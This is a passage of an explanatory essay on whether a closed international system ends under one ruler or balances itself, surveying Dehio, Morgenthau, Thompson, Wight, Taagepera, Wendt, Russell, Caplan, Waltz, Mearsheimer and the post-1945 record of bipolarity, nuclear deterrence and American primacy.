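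The outside power has to be beyond the bidder's reach. Between 1803 and 1805 Napoleon assembled more than 150,000 men at Boulogne and nearby ports to invade England. He never controlled the Channel long enough to attempt it, and in August 1805 he marched them off to fight Austria instead. Majocchi, following Dehio, thinks this kind of safety also explains why Britain and the United States could have liberal governments. They could leave their defence to a navy, whereas Prussia had strong neighbours on several sides and organised itself around its army. Russia fits this explanation less well, since it was also very hard to conquer but remained an autocracy.

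The outside power must also be large enough to change the result. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft, while German factories built about 40,000. Morgenthau counts American productivity as a decisive factor in the victory. The war had stimulated it while damaging every other country's. The size required depends on the size of the state seeking dominance, and it rose over time. In 1588 England was a serious obstacle to Philip II, but a country of the same relative weight could not have stopped Hitler.

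Outside powers can restore a balance only if their help comes in time. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940, while the United States was neutral and the Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler. American, British and Canadian troops could land in Normandy four years later because Britain had held out and gave them a base to sail from. Dehio observed that the island power's resources reached full strength only during the war, so another power had to survive the early years.

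The remaining condition is that the outsider has its own reason to act. When Louis XIV attacked the Dutch Republic in 1672, England joined the war on his side. Levy notes that this was the only one of Louis's three major wars in which England sided with him. England was just as safe behind the Channel in 1672 as it was in 1689, when it fought against France in the next of these wars. By then, the Dutch leader William of Orange had taken the English throne.

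This last condition seems the least dependable. A government's view of its interests can change with an election or a revolution, whereas distance and size change slowly and other states can observe them. In 1919 the United States was safe and large and already had an army in Europe, but it still withdrew from the continent.

### Morgenthau on the new balance of power

Hans Morgenthau reached a similar conclusion through theory in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), a textbook that taught many American students how to think about power. He argued that the post-war balance of power had lost much of its earlier flexibility.

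One loss was the balancer, a state that stands apart from the alliances and supports whichever side is weaker. Britain had often played this role, and continental governments had to be careful because they did not know which side it would join. After 1945 Britain was firmly on the American side and was no longer strong enough to decide the outcome by leaving.

The alliances had also become rigid. In 1915 both sides in the First World War offered Italy territory because they thought its army might decide the war. After 1945 the two superpowers were so much stronger than their allies that no single ally could shift the balance by changing sides. The colonial frontier, Europe's old outlet, had also disappeared.

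Morgenthau's balancer restrains other states by keeping its choice of side open, so it can be useful before a war begins, whereas Dehio's flanking powers mattered mostly after the bidder for hegemony had started winning. A closed system can still have a balancer, because any uncommitted state with enough weight can fill the role. China came close to this in the 1970s, when it had broken with the Soviet Union and President Nixon's 1972 visit to Beijing made Moscow worry about China and the United States working together. Morgenthau therefore probably overstated the system's rigidity, and the absence of a war between the superpowers also counts against his gloomier expectations.

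### Thompson's test and the quarrel over sea power

Dehio worked from narrative history and made no systematic measurements. Thompson had to measure both land and sea power to show that their peaks alternated.

Thompson measured land power by the size of armies. An earlier collection of figures had exaggerated some armies and left many out, so he used a new one built from about 150 sources. For sea power he needed a measure that could follow changes in technology. The measure counts armed, state-owned ships that could cross an ocean until 1654, and then ships of the line, the largest sailing warships. The number of guns a ship needed to qualify rose from 30 to 60 over the next century. Battleships replace ships of the line from the 1860s, and figures for naval spending smooth out the sudden changes of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

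One of the article's reviewers found it odd that sea power and land power peak in turn, since sea power would seem better able to check land power if the two peaked together. Thompson answers that the decline of the leading sea power gives a land power room to rise. The threat from that land power then leads to a new concentration of sea power, which defeats it.

On this reading, the outside powers were usually weak when a state bidding for dominance began to rise. This makes the condition about time harder to meet, because the states nearest the bidder had to hold out while their rescuer built ships.

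The test relies on fleet and army sizes, which do not show who won a war or why, and a handful of peaks in 450 years is a small sample. Thompson accepts that China, India and Persia also had very large armies in these centuries, but argues that this does little harm to a study that treats Europe as one region among others. The test also stops in 1945, so it cannot show how a system behaves after losing its outside powers.

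Thompson disagrees with Dehio's view that land power gained the advantage over sea power after the Second World War. His school of thought ties world leadership to navies and, more recently, to air and space forces, and does not accept that these forces lost their importance. For the years after 1945, Rasler and Thompson measure naval strength by heavy aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines and the missile warheads that submarines carry. They find that only four states since 1494 have held at least half of the world's naval strength: Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States.

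This disagreement matters for judging how closed the world became in 1945. If Thompson is right, Europe and Asia still had an outside power, because the United States lay across an ocean from any state that tried to dominate them and could do for both what Britain had done for Europe. But opponents of the United States had no outside power to help them, since no state of comparable strength lay beyond American reach and outside the US-Soviet rivalry.

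### Dehio's warning about the future

Dehio's account is easy to turn into a forecast, either that the next bidder for dominance will win because no outsiders remain, or that it will lose because every bidder so far has lost. The second forecast still has supporters. In 2003, shortly after the invasion of Iraq, the German historian Volker Ullrich recommended Dehio to readers of the newspaper *Die Zeit*. He drew from such classics the lesson that every attempt to dominate the world had failed, and urged Europe to build a counterweight to the United States. Il Riformista's *Corsi e ricorsi nel labirinto della storia* (2025), a review of the new Italian edition, also recommends the book to readers trying to understand a world moving toward an unknown realignment.

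According to the introduction in *Ludwig Dehio*, Dehio warned readers at the height of the Cold War not to infer the result of a future struggle from the results of past ones, and above all not to project current trends into the future. Rasler and Thompson, by contrast, base their timetable of world leadership on the rhythm of the previous five centuries, and it includes a period of global war or some other decisive contest from 2030 to 2050.

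Dehio's caution is the better guide here, for a reason that follows from his own theory. In all six of his European cases, the coalition had an outside or flanking power on its side, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a coalition without one would succeed. The defeats of earlier bidders are therefore no reassurance once no such power remains, but the loss of outside powers does not prove that the next bidder must win.

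He predicted only that the tendency to unite a shrinking globe would continue unless people everywhere gave up both modern civilisation and the struggle for power. He would not say how unification might come about. The world could be united by a conqueror or by a federation of the kind Dehio's Italian admirers wanted for Europe.

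## The claim that a closed system ends under a single ruler

Dehio left open how the world might be united. The British scholar Martin Wight thought, from the history of earlier states systems, that it would probably happen by conquest. In *Systems of States*, a posthumous collection of his papers published in 1977, he observed that most states systems had ended in a universal empire and asked whether any had avoided it. Rome took over the Greek cities and the kingdoms of Alexander's successors. In China, Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals in 221 BC.

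Arnold Toynbee, who influenced Martin Wight, regarded universal empire as a late stage in the decline of a civilisation and expected the empire to break down in turn. A closed system might therefore come under one ruler without staying that way, so the claim that it will unify and the claim that it will remain unified need separate evidence.

### Why a balance might not last

Wight reasoned that a system can go on containing separate states only while power is balanced among them. The balance is inherently unstable, he argued, so sooner or later its conflicts will leave one state with a monopoly of power. He offered this as an inference one might draw from the record, not as a law. In a chapter on dominant powers, excerpted in *IR Folks from Times Past* (2013), he also wrote that every dominant power aspires "to become a universal empire", and that only a coalition of most of the other powers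 has ever defeated such an attempt.

The argument is stronger than it first looks, because one successful bid for sole rule ends a balance, however many earlier bids failed. If each bid had a one-in-ten chance of success, a balance would survive six bids about 53 per cent of the time and twenty bids about 12 per cent of the time. Even a very small chance of success would eventually produce a single ruler if the bids continued. The reasoning fails if the chance of success shrinks over time, or if empires break up again into separate states.

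States do not balance as reliably as some theorists once thought. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a scholar's summary of his review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory. For example, Kaufman and colleagues compared eight state systems and found that balances often broke down.

Davis's *Victims of Success?*, a study of what happens to alliances after they win, starts instead from the fact that "world empire has never occurred". Davis and Wight can both be right, because Wight's empires filled only the region whose states regularly dealt with one another. Yost credits Wight with noticing that the boundaries of a states system can be ambiguous. For example, if Parthia belonged to Rome's system, then Rome never unified that system. Wherever the boundary is drawn, every empire so far has had something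 outside it, so nobody has seen how a universal empire behaves in a fully closed system.

### Extrapolating the number of states

Several scholars have used the long decline in the number of independent political units to estimate when a single world state would arrive. The American anthropologist Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, called the growth of villages into states an "irresistible trend". In 1978 he estimated that the world had about 600,000 of these units in 1000 BC, most of them tiny, and projected that the number would fall to one around 2300.

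The date of 2300 depends heavily on the shape of the curve. There are now about 200 states. If the number had fallen from 600,000 to 200 by a constant percentage each year, and continued to fall at that rate, it would reach one shortly before the year 4000. For that to happen by 2300, the decline would have to speed up a great deal.

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used a measure that gives large states more weight, partly because historians know so little about the small ones. To find the "effective number" of states, he took each state's share of the world's land, squared the shares, added them up and divided one by the total:

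N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Three equal states give an effective number of three. Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land also give three, because the smallest has little effect on the result. Taagepera measured areas from historical atlases covering five thousand years and calculated a second effective number from shares of world population.

He then assumed that each number falls by a constant percentage a year, because he had no theoretical reason to expect the rate to change. The two curves also have to reach one together, since a state that ruled all the land would rule all the people. With *t* as the year AD, the best fits were:

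- by land area, N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t), which halves about every 365 years and reaches one around 3800
- by population, N = 31 e^(−0.0008t), which halves about every 870 years and reaches one around 4300

Two slightly adjusted curves do meet at a value of one, in the year 3982. Taagepera treats such a date as the point where a single world state becomes as likely as not. The land figures have differed from their curve by up to a factor of ten in either direction. At the low end of that range, a single state could appear briefly around 2600.

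Taagepera compares his result with earlier forecasts by Carneiro, Raoul Naroll and Louis Marano.

| Forecast | What it extends into the future | Single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Size of the largest states | Even chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent political units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, by land | Effective number of states | About 3800 |
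| Taagepera, by population | Effective number of states | About 4300 |

These dates are two thousand years apart, although the forecasters all worked from roughly the same history. Naroll's date is early partly because he assumed the world would always contain a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

The population curve has a more serious weakness. The effective number by population had fallen to about five by AD 100, when Rome and Han China ruled a large part of humanity, and Taagepera acknowledges that it has been "essentially stationary" since. In 1995 it was 15, while his curve gives about six. Nearly all the decline happened in the first three thousand years, and a series starting in AD 100 would show no trend toward a world state.

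The land curve fits better, but much of the growth it shows came from expansion into open space. Taagepera points out in a footnote that empires often reached record sizes by taking sparsely populated land, such as the steppe under the Mongols and the Canadian tundra and Australian desert under Britain. Almost no such land is left, so an empire can now set a new record only by conquering or absorbing other organised states, which is probably harder. The trend is therefore a poor guide to a closed world, because it comes from one that was still open. At its peak in 1925, the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land, and the effective number of states was nine. By 1995 the number had risen to 24.

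Carneiro's theory of how the first states arose is the best reason to think that closure itself encourages unification. He argued in 1970 that states first formed where defeated people could not leave. In the Amazon basin, a beaten village could move through the forest and clear new fields. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea blocked the way, so the losers had to stay and pay tribute, and the winners built larger and larger political units. The losers in a closed world also have nowhere to go. But a modern state that loses a war can find allies, or its people can make an occupation too expensive to continue. The number of states rose sharply after 1945, even though the world was by then closed.

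The size of empires has also grown very unevenly. Inoue, Álvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing World-Systems*, describe a cycle in which a large state rises and declines, and the next one usually reaches about the same size. Across five regional systems since the early Bronze Age, they counted only 21 occasions when a new state grew at least a third larger than the average of the previous three peaks. In 13 of these, the conqueror probably came from the margins of the system.

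### Wendt's road to a world state

A world state could form without conquest. The American political scientist Wendt (2003) argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that one will emerge whether or not anybody intends it, probably within 100 to 200 years, though he called the timing a guess. He defines a world state as an authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Its members could keep control of culture, economic policy and even national armies, as long as it could make binding decisions about the use of force. A completed European Union on a global scale would meet this definition.

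Part of the pressure toward a single ruler comes from weapons. States that fear one another compete to invent better ones, so war grows more destructive and a larger political unit is needed to protect people from it. Wendt does not think this pressure is enough to unite states, because nuclear deterrence lets them coexist despite their fear, and none can trust the others enough to disarm first.

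He therefore adds a desire for recognition, by which he means acceptance by others as someone with rights. People want it for themselves and for the groups they belong to, and some will die for it. An order that denies it to them has to rely on force, which is expensive. Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem left by the one before:

1. In a *system of states*, governments recognise no rights in one another. Strong states conquer weak ones, while equals wear each other down until they see that mutual recognition would cost less.
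2. In a *society of states*, governments accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Their citizens do the dying, and press them to stop as weapons improve.
3. In a *world society*, states settle disputes peacefully and recognise one another's citizens as well. But nobody has a duty to help if a rogue government attacks.
4. Under *collective security*, all the members defend any member. Each can still leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition from the others.
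5. In a *world state*, members give up the right to use force on their own authority, and recognition becomes enforceable.

The world can skip a stage or slip backwards. Wendt argues that if the Axis powers had won the Second World War, either their subjects would have revolted and restored a world of separate states, or the Axis would have had to recognise them as equals. A world empire that refuses its subjects recognition could therefore arise along the way, but he does not believe it would last.

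The hardest step is persuading the great powers to give up their freedom of action. Wendt expects weaker states and groups to acquire more destructive weapons, and smaller powers to federate, until keeping their privilege does the great powers more harm than good. He names North Korea as an example of the threat. North Korea has since tested nuclear weapons, beginning in 2006, but the great powers responded with sanctions, missile defences and summits, and none of them moved toward a common sovereign.

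Shannon's main objection to Wendt, in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon and Wendt, 2005), concerned human choice. Wendt had helped to found constructivism, which holds that states' identities and interests depend on how they treat one another and can therefore change. Shannon thought inevitability had no place in such a theory, because if people make the international order, they can also move it backward. A world state would then be possible but not certain. Wendt replied that his theory makes people more aware of how their daily actions help or hinder the outcome. He said it also gives them hope that a world state will come, and reason to believe that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

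Shannon has the stronger argument. A belief can encourage people to act even if it is false, and if their actions can hinder the outcome, Wendt needs a reason to think they will not hinder it indefinitely. In his original article, Wendt says that many paths lead to the same end and that every step back will eventually be followed by two forward. He sets no deadline, so it is hard to see what could count against this claim. He suggests some evidence to look for, including the falling number of political units and computer models of competing states, but concedes that none of it would be decisive.

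### Russell's deadline

In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". Human life would end, the survivors of a catastrophic fall in population would return to barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons would unite the world.

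The century ended with none of these. UnHerd (2021), an online magazine, suggested divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism, among other candidates, as the unforeseeable event. A plainer explanation is that both superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, with many of the weapons on submarines, so neither could expect to win a nuclear war. Russell wrote soon after the first Soviet atomic test, when politicians could still talk about winning one. He did not foresee how long two hostile governments could coexist while threatening each other.

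Russell did not find the outcome reassuring. In *The Last Essay*, written in the 1960s, he recalled that both sides had been willing to fight over Cuba in 1962 until "Khrushchev's nerve failed", and he asked whether anyone could count on that happening every time. Arithmetic supports him. If the risk of a general nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for fifty years would still have been about 60 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 8 per cent. The failed forecast is good evidence against a very high annual risk, and it shows that a closed system with two armed rivals can last for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system can last for centuries.

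The world did have one leading power by 2000. *Sovereignty in the Millennial World-System* calls this an "American tianxia", after the Chinese term for all the lands under heaven, which Chinese emperors claimed to rule. But Russell had specified a monopoly of the major weapons, and Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads. The United States could not direct Russian or Chinese foreign policy, so even the weaker term "hegemony" fits only part of the system.

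### Caplan on tyranny without foreigners

Russell expected that only force would create a world government, and that it would be despotic at first but gradually become tolerable. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter by the American economist Bryan Caplan in a book on global catastrophes, gave reasons to doubt that it would improve. A totalitarian government tries to control almost every part of its subjects' lives, usually through a single party with an official ideology and a secret police. Caplan feared that a totalitarian government ruling the whole world might last for a very long time, because foreigners had done much to end or soften earlier ones.

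Foreign armies can defeat such a government, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. Other countries can also outcompete it. By the 1980s Soviet leaders knew that their economy was falling behind Western economies and that they would eventually have trouble paying for an army equal to the West's. A world government could be just as inefficient, but there would be no other country to overtake it.

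People can also compare their country with a foreign one, as Voltaire's readers could with England. Most East Germans could watch West German television, and in 1989 tens of thousands left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia once they could. Rulers make comparisons too. Deng Xiaoping, who became China's leader after Mao Zedong, visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, shortly before he began his economic reforms. If every country had lived under the same system for generations, neither the public nor the leadership would have a working example of another one.

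Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will appear in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. Much of that difference follows by definition, since a world government cannot exist while there are still as many countries as before. The 25 per cent estimate is more informative, because even Caplan, who was among the people most worried about this outcome, thought a united world would probably escape it.

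### Collapse from within

Empires have often broken up without much help from outsiders. Taagepera found that 78 large states that had run their full course spent a median of 130 years above half their greatest stable size. Only 16 lasted three centuries or more. The median did not change over five thousand years, and larger states were not noticeably shorter-lived than smaller ones. He counts successive regimes on the same territory as one state if the gap between them is short, so the figure measures how long the territory held together, even when dynasties changed.

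Many of these empires broke up when a ruler died. Timur's empire, centred on Central Asia, shrank from 4.4 million square kilometres at his death in 1405 to 2.7 million ten years later. The Mongol empire was the largest the world had seen, and no foreign power could conquer it. But branches of Genghis Khan's family governed separate parts of it from about 1260, and the last formal union between them ended in 1310.

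Succession has also been a weak point for totalitarian governments, as Caplan recognised. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released about a million prisoners. Mao's widow and her allies were arrested within a month of his death in 1976. Leaders who had lived through the terror had good reason not to want another Stalin or Mao, even without foreign pressure. In North Korea, however, the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice with little sign of softening, even though a much richer and freer Korea lies just across the border. Caplan worried that medical advances might let a dictator live long enough to postpone succession more or less indefinitely.

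Secession and administrative decay tend to go together, because a ruler of a large territory has to give real power to distant officials. Taagepera traces the jump in the size of empires after about 600 BC to better ways of delegating power. Persia used relay stations to carry messages faster, and China later divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. When such controls fail, governors become independent rulers. The Islamic Caliphate held 11.1 million square kilometres in 750. Spain broke away in 756 and North Africa in 800, and a family of viceroys in Central Asia was independent by 875. In 885, the caliph was still the nominal overlord of 8.3 million square kilometres but controlled only 1.8 million.

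Any of this could happen to a world government. It might happen sooner, because a government with no rivals has one less reason to keep its army and officials in good order. Inoue and colleagues cite the historian Peter Turchin's argument that groups become unusually cohesive on a frontier where they face people of a very different culture. A world state would have no such frontier. Wendt noticed a similar difficulty, which is that nations usually define themselves against foreigners. He suggested that a world state could define itself against the violent past instead. That might work for a generation or two that remembered the violence, but it seems a weak bond after several centuries.

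Still, the historical figures probably overstate how fragile a world government would be. Each of Taagepera's 78 states had territory beyond its control, and even breakups that look internal often made use of that territory, or at least of distance from the rulers. The man who took Spain from the Caliphate in 756 was a prince of the previous dynasty who had escaped when the new rulers killed most of his family in Syria. He got beyond their reach by crossing North Africa, which nobody could do under a government that controlled every border and airport.

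Two East Asian cases come closer to a closed system. Qin's empire collapsed within four years of the First Emperor's death in 210 BC. Officials had forged an order that removed his heir, and conscripts had started a rebellion. No foreign power brought the empire down. But by 202 BC one rebel leader had defeated the others and founded the Han dynasty, which ruled most of the same territory for about four centuries. In Japan, the Tokugawa family kept the peace from the early seventeenth century and severely restricted foreign contact. Domains that had kept their own soldiers throughout Tokugawa rule overthrew the government in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand access.

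Qin's fall replaced one ruler with another, and Tokugawa rule gave way to a more centralised Japanese state. Neither collapse restored a lasting balance among independent states. Such a balance can return only if the parts of a failing empire have their own armed forces and revenue, and enough time to organise before one of them reconquers the rest. The caliph's governors had all of these because he had relied on them to run the provinces. A world ruler who could govern without such governors, perhaps by using AI to watch officials and replace soldiers, would leave far fewer places where a new state could start.

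## The claim that a closed system can balance itself

Kenneth Waltz argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could hold each other in check without an outside power, and more safely than the larger group of great powers that had run Europe before 1914. He made this argument in a 1964 article, *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, and again in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The case for a self-balancing system also rests on nuclear weapons, which let a state punish an attacker without help, and on oceans, which make distant conquest difficult. The years since 1945 are a fair test of these arguments because the system was closed throughout and the distribution of power in it changed twice.

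### Two powers that watch the whole globe

If there are several great powers, each can hope that another will deal with a threat. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, France would not act without Britain, and Britain did not want to act. Governments can also misjudge who will fight, as Germany's did about Britain in 1914. Waltz thought that two powers would make fewer of these mistakes, because each knows that the other is the danger and that no third state is strong enough to counter it.

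Each therefore watches the other everywhere, and no region is so remote that either can safely ignore a loss there. A communist insurgency in Greece brought American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947. Western plans for a West German state led to the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. In January 1950 the American secretary of state left South Korea outside the line that American forces would defend, but American troops were fighting there within two weeks of North Korea's invasion that June.

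Two such powers balance mainly by building up their own strength. In 1914 Germany had only one dependable great-power ally, Austria-Hungary, and needed to keep it, so it backed Austria against Serbia. Allies mattered less after 1945. China joined the Soviet side in 1950 and broke with it about ten years later, and France left NATO's military command in 1966, but each superpower remained the only serious threat to the other. A government also has more control over its own arms production than over its allies' loyalty.

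This is why Waltz's account needs no outside rescuer. Dehio's coalitions needed Britain or the United States because no continental state could match a state bidding for dominance alone. After 1945, each superpower already had the other to match it. In *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) found that over the past two centuries great powers consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances, but typically avoided forming alliances to balance. That supports Waltz's emphasis on internal effort, but it need not contradict Dehio, whose coalitions won only after a bidder had beaten several of its neighbours.

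Waltz admitted that two powers so alert to each other would overreact. He thought this a smaller evil than miscalculation, since it would lead only to extra spending and limited wars. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed several million people, most of them Koreans and Vietnamese, so they were limited mainly for the superpowers.

### How the Cold War balance held and ended

The two sides were never equal in wealth. The output figures below are given both adjusted for prices and at exchange rates, because the choice makes a large difference for China. Price-adjusted figures account for a dollar buying more in a poor country. Exchange-rate figures better reflect what a country can buy abroad. The historical estimates are from the economic historian Angus Maddison, the 1991 exchange-rate figures are from the World Bank, and the 2025 figures are International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates from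 October of that year. The military figures are from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Share of world total, per cent | Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, price-adjusted (Maddison) | 1950 | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Output, price-adjusted (Maddison) | 1991 | 21 | 7 | 8 |
| Output, price-adjusted (IMF) | 2025 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
| Output at exchange rates (World Bank) | 1991 | 26 | 2 (Russia) | 2 |
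| Output at exchange rates (IMF) | 2025 | 26 | 2 | 17 |
| Military spending | 2024 | 37 | 5.5 | 12 |

The two price-adjusted series do not join neatly. The IMF's figure for China in 1991 is only about half of Maddison's.

In 1950 the Soviet economy was about a third the size of the American one. Soviet leaders made up for this by giving the armed forces a much larger share of output. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb by 1949, four years after the United States, and in 1957 it launched the first satellite on a rocket built to carry a warhead across the world. The United States raised its military spending from about 5 per cent of output in 1950 to about 14 per cent in 1953. By the early 1970s each side could destroy the other, and no outside power had helped to bring that about.

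Those decades support Waltz's argument, but the way they ended supports it less well. In 1979 he expected superpowers to remain few for a long time because becoming one cost so much. He gave much less thought to the possibility that one of them might stop being a superpower. On Maddison's figures, Soviet output rose to about 44 per cent of the American level in the mid-1970s but had fallen to 32 per cent by 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up.

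Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that events had gone as one would expect from his theory. He had written that the Cold War would last as long as the two-power structure did, and it ended when that structure disappeared. This is true but not very impressive, since the theory did not explain why the structure disappeared when it did. A state that balances by its own efforts must be able to pay for them. For a closed system, the important case is when one of only two balancers can no longer pay, because no third state of similar size is available to take its place.

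### States that can retaliate

A country has a second-strike force if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do the attacker terrible damage. Waltz held that two countries have reached nuclear parity once both have such a force, even if one has more weapons than the other.

His example was China, which by his count in 2000 had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He asked whether an American president would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego on the belief that American forces could find and destroy every missile. Even if each of 18 missiles had only an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, the chance that at least one would survive is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The chances are not independent, because an attacker who had discovered how China hid one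 missile might well find the rest. His question is easier to answer now that China has expanded its arsenal, which reached about 600 warheads by 2025.

A nuclear force that can retaliate does much of what Europe's rescuers used to do. After its defeat in 1940, France had to wait four years for rescue. It has had its own nuclear weapons since the 1960s, partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris. A state that can retaliate does not need to survive until help arrives, because an invader must expect immediate punishment.

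However, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others must rely on their own armies or on another state's promise to defend them. The weapons also protect a state from conquest but not from decline. The Soviet Union broke up while it had tens of thousands of warheads.

An attacker's nuclear weapons can even deter other powers that are strong enough to rescue its victim. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies sent weapons and money but would not send troops to fight, largely because they feared a nuclear war. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons of its own, having given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s.

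The nuclear powers have not behaved as though the threat of retaliation were enough to keep them secure. Defense Priorities notes that they have repeatedly sought an advantage that might let them win a nuclear war. They still compete in conventional arms, partly because nobody can be sure that a state would risk suicide even to save its independence, and partly because they want options short of all-out nuclear war in a crisis. The argument also requires the retaliatory force to stay hidden or protected, which better sensors, perhaps guided by AI, might prevent.

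Peace among the major powers has lasted longer than most people expected in 1950. A Hoover Institution essay from about 2014 credits nuclear weapons with making leaders more cautious, and says the major powers have not fought each other directly since 1945. Chinese and American troops did fight in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so that war is fairly consistent with the essay's explanation. The essay also suggests that conquest had become less attractive for other reasons, which makes it hard to say how much of the peace is due to the weapons.

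Luck may partly explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

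In both incidents, a great deal depended on which officer happened to be present. Deterrence theory is mostly about governments weighing costs, so the incidents don't clearly support it, even though Arkhipov's and Petrov's caution can be read as evidence that nuclear weapons make people careful. Several decades without a nuclear war, like the failure of Russell's forecast, are only weak evidence that the arrangement can last for centuries.

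### Oceans inside a closed system

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state is likely to dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer another great power. He called this obstacle "the stopping power of water". Ships can easily carry an army to a friendly port, but landing it on a defended coast is far harder, because only a small part of the force can come ashore at first, while the defender brings up reinforcements by road and rail.

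By Mearsheimer's count, invaders attacked France and Russia twelve times between 1792 and 1945. Eleven of the attacks came over land. The other, the British and French expedition to the Crimea in the 1850s, came by sea. Nobody invaded Britain or the United States in that period, apart from smaller operations such as the British raid that burned Washington in 1814. The major Allied landings of 1943 and 1944 succeeded against Germany when most of its army was fighting in the east and the Allies controlled the air.

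On this view, the most a great power can realistically hope for is to dominate its own region and stop any other state from dominating another. Mearsheimer regarded the United States as the only modern state to have achieved regional hegemony. He thought a state could achieve global hegemony only if it could devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation. The argument from oceans therefore depends partly on nuclear deterrence.

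If Mearsheimer is right, a closed system can contain something much like an outside power. A state across an ocean is inside the system because it deals with all the others every day, but it is still hard to invade. Mackinder feared that a state in control of Eurasia would build a fleet and go on to rule the world. Mearsheimer would reply that even a very large fleet has to land its army somewhere, and that American forces would be there to oppose the landing.

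The argument concerns conquest, but hegemony requires only control over another state's foreign policy. In 2000 the United States had about 100,000 troops in western Europe and as many in East Asia, across an ocean from home and with the consent of the host governments. The oceans had not kept American influence out, and in 1956 the United States had made Britain leave Suez by threatening the pound.

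Distance may even make hegemony easier to accept. Waltz quotes a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but "not on one of our own", because a European leader would be a hegemon next door. Levy and Thompson's finding that states seldom combined against the leading sea power fits this preference. Oceans help protect states from invasion, but they may also make states less wary of a dominant power that does not need to invade.

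### American primacy after 1991

After the Soviet Union broke up, the world had one superpower and no outside state to restrain it. Over the next few years the American lead grew. The American economy expanded by 27 per cent between 1990 and 1998, compared with 15 per cent for the European Union and 9 per cent for Japan.

Waltz thought a one-power system was the least durable kind, for two reasons. A dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. And even if it behaves well, weaker states worry about how it will behave later, so they arm themselves or look for allies. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, first published in 1993, he named Germany or a west European state, Japan and China as the likely new great powers, though he expected the United States to stay ahead for some years.

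Seven years later, in an article section headed "Balancing Power: Not Today but Tomorrow", he had to explain why balancing was so slow. He wrote that earlier great wars had left several great powers, which could form a new balance fairly quickly, but the Cold War had left only one. He held that a new balance would come, but that no one could use theory to predict when.

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was so far ahead that any coalition strong enough to oppose it would have had to include nearly all the other major powers. Germany, Russia, Japan and China were poor candidates for such an alliance because each had strong neighbours who would react to its growth long before the United States had to. An American build-up, by contrast, took place an ocean away from anyone who might have felt threatened. Wohlforth accepted that the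 balance would eventually return but thought it could take decades.

His forecast held up better than Waltz's. Waltz had expected Japan to become a great power and build nuclear weapons as memories of the Second World War faded, and in 2000 he judged it closer to great-power status than China. Japan's economy barely grew for much of the next two decades, and it stayed under American protection. Waltz was more accurate about the European Union, which he thought had the resources it needed but lacked the ability to decide. He also warned that enlarging NATO would push Russia toward China. The two governments declared a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, although other quarrels with Washington had also brought them together.

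Some scholars argued that balancing had begun in a milder form, which Robert Pape and T. V. Paul called "soft balancing". In 2003, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed the American invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory. Kaufman and colleagues report the objection that such conduct looks the same as ordinary diplomatic friction, and they warn against stretching the term "balancing" to fit a theory that requires it. The objection seems right, at least for Iraq, since the invasion went ahead.

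The years after 1991 are evidence against the fear that a closed system with one leading power must soon come under a single ruler. The United States did not take over Russia or China, whose nuclear forces made any attempt impractical. It overthrew the Iraqi government in three weeks but then failed for years to control the country.

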